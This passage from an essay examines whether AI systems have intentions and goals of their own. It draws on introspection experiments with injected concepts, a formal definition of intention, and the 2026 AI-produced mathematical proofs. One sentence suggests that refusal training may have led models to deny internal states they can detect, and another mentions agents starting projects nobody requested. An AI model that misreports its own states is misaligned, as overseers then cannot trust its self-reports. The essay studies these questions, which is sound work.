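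Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the reply. The model now accepted the word as intentional. Since the text was the same both times, the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and not only on rereading the text and noticing that "bread" was out of place. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models.

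Researchers can trick the model into claiming that it chose a word it did not choose, but people make similar mistakes. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the time they did not notice the swap, and they went on to explain why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

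Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models have an internal measure of how surprising each incoming word is, which affects how certain they are about the next one. A model could use such a measure to compare the word it was about to write with the word that appeared, and report an accident if they differ. However, when models say explicitly that somebody has prefilled a reply, they rely on a different mechanism, which operates only just before they give that answer.

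Lindsey's most quoted figure, a success rate of about 20 per cent, comes from a different experiment. Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. In one case the injected pattern represented text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 immediately reported something to do with loudness or shouting. It could not have worked this out from its own reply, because it had not yet written anything about shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 achieved the 20 per cent rate with the injection at the best strength and in the best part of the network. Lindsey stresses that failure is the norm, and that models may invent the other details they give about such experiences.

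Later work has mostly confirmed that models can detect injected concepts, but not that they can identify them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably name the injected concept, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words.

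The 20 per cent rate may also understate what models detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of detection appear in the middle layers and then weaken before the model answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models made no false reports without an injection, and that weakening their tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50 per cent. Training models to refuse may therefore have taught them to deny things they can detect about themselves.

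*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately but asks whether they do so by representing their own states or just by sensing and reporting irregularities, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing itself. Lindsey acknowledges not having directly shown that models represent their own states. If models are only sensitive to irregularities, these experiments provide very little evidence about whether they are aware of their goals. Even a model that represented its own goals might have no experience of them.

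"Bread" is also an easy case, because the model would never have written it. A test closer to creative work would replace one line of a model's poem with an equally good line by another model, then ask the first model which line it didn't write. There is some reason to expect a good model to do better than chance. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each of five large models was more certain when continuing its own text than when continuing text by any of the other four, even though all five had answered the same prompts.

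### What would happen if the outcome were guaranteed

Researchers can also study intention without relying on what a model says about itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the outcomes that give an agent its reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome already been guaranteed. For an agent that chooses action *A* over action *B*, a simplified version says that it intends outcome *O* if

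E[*U* | *B*] < E[*U* | *A*] ≤ E[*U* | *B*, with *O* guaranteed]

where E[*U*] is the expected value of the result by the agent's own standard.

Suppose a program writing the second line of a couplet gets 10 points for a rhyme and loses 2 for a clumsy phrase. It can build the line around "like a starving rabbit", which is clumsy but certain to rhyme, for 8 points. Or it can write freely, with a 3 in 10 chance of a rhyme, for an expected 3 points, so it uses the clumsy phrase. If an editor promised to supply a rhyme whatever the program wrote, writing freely would earn 10 points, and the program would no longer have a reason to use that phrase. By this definition, it used the phrase with the intention of making a rhyme.

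The rabbit also makes the line longer. But if the editor promised only to make the line longer, writing freely would still earn 3 points and the program would keep the rabbit. The extra length is therefore an unintended side effect. The definition also avoids a problem with an earlier one, under which agents could count as intending outcomes they cannot influence.

This is a more precise version of goal direction, and it requires neither an advance plan nor consciousness. By this standard, the image networks clearly do not intend the novelty of their pictures, because they would process each patch exactly as before if somebody guaranteed that the pictures would be new.

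The definition is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes down its points. A more informative test is to change the situation and see whether the finished model adjusts. One could also ask whether training would have produced the same behaviour if every line had automatically come with a rhyme. But that would reveal what the training selected for, and the finished model might still prepare rhymes when this was no longer necessary.

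Researchers could use the alternate uses task to test whether a model aims for originality. They would ask copies of the model for original uses for a brick, but tell some of them that every answer would receive full marks for originality, so only usefulness would affect the score. If those copies switched to ordinary answers, such as building walls and propping open doors, the others probably gave stranger answers partly because they were aiming for originality. The model would have to believe the promise, and researchers would need to check that it wasn't treating the mention of usefulness as a new instruction. Even a clear result would leave open whether the goal was the model's own, because the model would be aiming for originality only after being asked.

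## Mathematical and scientific discoveries made by AI

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid some of the difficulties of tests that measure originality by asking for uses for a brick. If nobody has proved a conjecture, a model that proves it cannot have copied the proof from its training text, and an incorrect proof fails however unusual it is. Such proofs are therefore the best evidence that AI systems can produce historical novelty. Their value as evidence of intention depends on who chose the problem, supplied the method, and judged the result, and on what exactly was new.

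### Move 37

In March 2016, on move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A professional would normally have played closer to the edge, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. One network, which DeepMind had first trained on human games, suggested moves. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and the search used both to explore possible continuations. AlphaGo estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37, but the search still selected it.

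DeepMind chose the goal and designed the method, and the rules of Go determined who won. AlphaGo planned ahead by representing the positions that might follow a move before playing it. But it was trying to win, not to be original. A guarantee that its next move would be unprecedented would not have changed its reasons for preferring one move to another. By the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the novelty of move 37 was therefore a side effect.

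The philosopher Marta Halina, in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), compared AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight. An ape might get food out of a tube by trying things until one works, or it might work out a solution before it acts. Halina argued that AlphaGo does something like the latter, since its search builds and evaluates scenarios. But she thought it lacked the generality of animal insight, because it could use its abilities only for Go. This criticism was fair to AlphaGo, but it applies much less to the language models behind the discoveries of 2026, which can also write poems and programs.

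### Answers that experts did not expect

Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. The usual method for two *n* by *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within larger matrices reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Researchers call the lowest possible exponent ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to write down.

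Doubling the size of two *n* × *n* matrices increases the work of multiplying them by a factor of about 2^ω. That factor is 8 for the usual method and 7 for Strassen's, and it would be 4 if ω were 2, as many researchers expected. OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4, which makes the factor about 4.8. The models produced the faster method first, and OpenAI published it on 6 October 2026. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it to other researchers three weeks later. The proof that no method can do better followed on 24 November, in a preprint that *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes as 111 pages long.

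A program might find a faster method by trying a great many, but it could not prove in this way that nothing faster exists, because the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that he never expected a proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

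Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models also proved the exponential time hypothesis false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time a computer needs to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. 杨 (2026) notes in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true.

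These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only repeat the prevailing view in its training text, since the prevailing view was wrong. But the methods are better evidence of the models' originality than the results are, because the exponent is 9/4 whoever works it out, and it would have been just as surprising if it had come from a routine calculation.

### New ideas and new combinations

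When waves come together, they can become very strong in one place, as sound does at the focus of a curved wall. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says that this focusing is always brief, so the waves are typically much less concentrated than at their peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. One of the methods in the models' proof involved inventing an equation.

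According to 杨, the key was a new auxiliary partial differential equation. Partial differential equations describe how something like heat or a wave changes across space and time. An auxiliary equation isn't part of the original problem, but its solutions reveal something about it. Mathematicians have long used this strategy, so the model's contribution was the particular equation.

Mathematicians have said more about the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof by the third day of its run. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture with a dial wired to on-off switches. Suppose there are four switches, each worth 0 or 1, and the dial reads

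*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in the reading when somebody flips it, averaged over all 16 settings. Switch 4 always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switches 1 and 2 each matter only when the other is on, so each has an influence of 0.02. The conjecture says that if a dial's reading stays between 0 and 1 and varies a fair amount, at least one switch must have a fair amount of influence, however many switches there are. The minimum influence depends on the variance and on the degree, which is the largest number of switches multiplied together in one term (here, two).

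The influence of individual input bits matters to quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in those bits. If the computer reads its input *T* times, the polynomial's degree is at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on until no bit has much influence. By then the probability hardly varies with the unread bits, so the ordinary computer knows roughly what it is. Quantum computers therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers.

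PSI credits ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer, and others. Guy Blanc and three colleagues, who had settled a special case in August, wrote to the company that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". In Boden's terms, the proof is an example of combinational creativity, though of a very high order. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

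The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also relied on human tools. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other like clay. A stricter standard requires the change to be smooth. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches a sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which an OpenAI model constructed spaces that match a sphere only by the looser standard.

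Mathematicians can't test every smooth change individually, so they look for an invariant, something they can calculate from a space that no smooth change can alter. If it differs between two spaces, no smooth change can turn one into the other. One of the model's two proofs uses an invariant called the lasagna module, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined. It keeps track of surfaces inside a four-dimensional space and of the knotted loops where those surfaces meet small balls. 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that the model built surfaces from pairs of parallel doughnut shapes facing opposite ways, and showed that these surfaces are independent of each other in the invariant. This distinguishes the new spheres from the ordinary one.

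In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted that one proof follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop. The other proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. People had invented the invariant, and the model found the spheres and worked out how to tell them apart, which is a lot, although a topologist would recognise the plan.

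OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is probably the best candidate among the year's proofs for a radically new idea. The conjecture implies that, for many problems that computers can solve only approximately, doing even slightly better than a standard technique is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets someone detect errors by checking only a few places. The new code differs from the long code and the short code that earlier researchers had used. Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness", complained that she could not read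 the paper without help from an AI, and thought there might be a proof that used a more natural code.

These were first impressions from the evening the proof came out. Once people understand the code, they may find that it combines familiar parts. But human ideas also tend to look less strange once a textbook has explained them. None of these proofs is transformational in the sense of changing what counts as a proof, and calling the new code transformational would require a different measure of the conceptual space.

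### Records set with a known method

The record-breaking elliptic curves of 2026 involved much less novelty. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are both fractions. A straight line through two such points generally meets the curve at another such point, so a few points can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, and the record took 18 years to rise from 28 to 29.

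Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the cryptographer Ava Howell found curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days, using an internal version of Claude and a fairly simple prompt. Both know the field well. Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, traces the year's records to a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Roughly, the technique is to start with a family of curves that already have many independent points and search it for members with a few more.

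The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo thought it unfortunate that somebody had to reverse engineer Claude's curves to show that they depended on work by Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun (theHigherGeometer, 2026). In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took back the record with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists all 32 points, and anyone with suitable software can confirm that they lie on the curve.

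Claude's curves were historically novel, since nobody had written them down before. Claude was also working towards a goal, at least as clearly as the models that proved the conjectures were. The curves seem less creative than the Unique Games proof because Claude used somebody else's method, but a system can be just as goal-directed when it follows a method as when it invents one.

### Guided search and exhaustive search

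Gaut's objection to Goodyear's exhaustive search might also apply to a model that produces proofs until one passes a computer check. The way OpenAI got its results gives this some support. It released 372 of them at once on 6 October, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than nine in ten.

However, blind search could hardly have solved any of these problems. If a proof takes 500 steps and each step has only ten options, there are 10^500 possible sequences, far more than all the computers on Earth could check. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took on average about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro users get. To find a proof in that time, a model has to propose useful steps far more often than chance would. Its suggestions must therefore depend on the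 theorem it is trying to prove, unlike the random words that Kauppinen's Anna proposes.

The model also needs to recognise when a step has gone wrong. Many of the proofs of 2026 come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that writing these versions used to be slow expert work, but AI systems became much better at it in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had written a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A model that can write Lean can find out that an attempt has failed and try to repair it, which is a clear case of adjusting to an obstacle.

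Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. People still have to judge whether a theorem is important and whether its formal statement means what mathematicians intended. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 proofs and repaired 14, and only 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. A system that relies on Lean evaluates its work better than The Painting Fool did, but it uses a standard that mathematicians have agreed on, and there is no sign that any of these models has tried to change that standard.

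### Who chose the problems

People posed all of these problems and chose to have a model work on them. A model asked to prove a conjecture is trying to find a proof, and if one were already in its training text, reciting it would do just as well. The proofs were new because people had picked unsolved problems, so in that sense much of the intention to produce something new was theirs.

A human mathematician may be in the same position, though. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, which was over 350 years old when he proved it, and he presumably cared more about whether it was true than whether his methods were unusual. Wiles still gets the credit for the proof, so a mathematician can solve a problem creatively without having posed it. But Wiles had his own reason to work on the theorem, which the models of 2026 may lack. He had wanted to prove it since he was ten, and he spent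 seven years on it, largely in secret.

Within a problem, the models made many choices that no person made for them, such as using an auxiliary equation or inventing a bizarre new code. "Invent a code that passes this test" would be a broad plan in Allen's sense, with its own steps, so the model seems to have done much of the planning. It is hard to be certain how the model planned, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

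Examples of a system choosing a whole question are rarer and less impressive. In the late 1990s, Colton's program HR made up new mathematical concepts and looked for patterns in them. One concept was numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR correctly conjectured that all odd numbers of this kind are perfect squares. The concept was new to HR and to Colton, but two mathematicians had already published it in 1990. HR chose the question using its programmer's measures of what is interesting.

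PSI's system may have gone slightly beyond what its instructions required. After it proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the company assigned it related open problems, and while working on them it improved its original theorem twice. Stronger versions of a theorem often turn up during work on similar ones, so this is at most a small sign of independent curiosity. Szeider's agents did start projects that nobody had requested, but starting a project is much easier than finding something new and important in it.

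The discoveries are historically novel, and the systems reached them by working towards a goal and correcting their course rather than by luck or exhaustive search. This shows goal direction, and quite plausibly advance planning. The discoveries provide hardly any evidence for or against goal ownership, because someone had already supplied the goal in every important case. A system could have produced the same proofs whether or not it had concerns of its own.

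### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In Einstein's theory, gravity is a consequence of the way matter bends space and time, rather than a force acting across space.

The model would have most of the ideas and data it needed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, and got about half the correct value. The model's task would partly be to combine these results. But it would also have to give up the assumption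 that space is flat, which hardly any physicist had thought to question, so success would be a good example of transformational creativity.

The answer would be harder to judge than one in mathematics, because Lean can check whether a theory's equations follow from its assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true. In 1912, Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was also compatible with special relativity. A model that proposed a similar theory would have made a respectable attempt but been wrong, and the theory's failure to account for Mercury's orbit would have been a reason to keep looking.

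A failure would be difficult to interpret because far less text survives from before 1912 than current models train on, so the model might be too weak. A success would be suspect if the collection included even one later encyclopedia article. The wording of the request could also reveal too much. "Consider whether space might be curved" would give away the central idea, and even "find a theory of gravity that fits special relativity" would supply the problem that Einstein set himself in 1907.

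For the test to bear on whether a model has its own goals, researchers would have to give it the writing available in 1911 and plenty of time, without mentioning gravity or setting it a problem, and see what it worked on. Einstein spent eight years on gravity and kept working on it after the equations he published in 1913 turned out to be wrong. If a model kept returning to gravity after its equations had failed, without being asked to, that would be better evidence that it has its own goals than any of the proofs of 2026.
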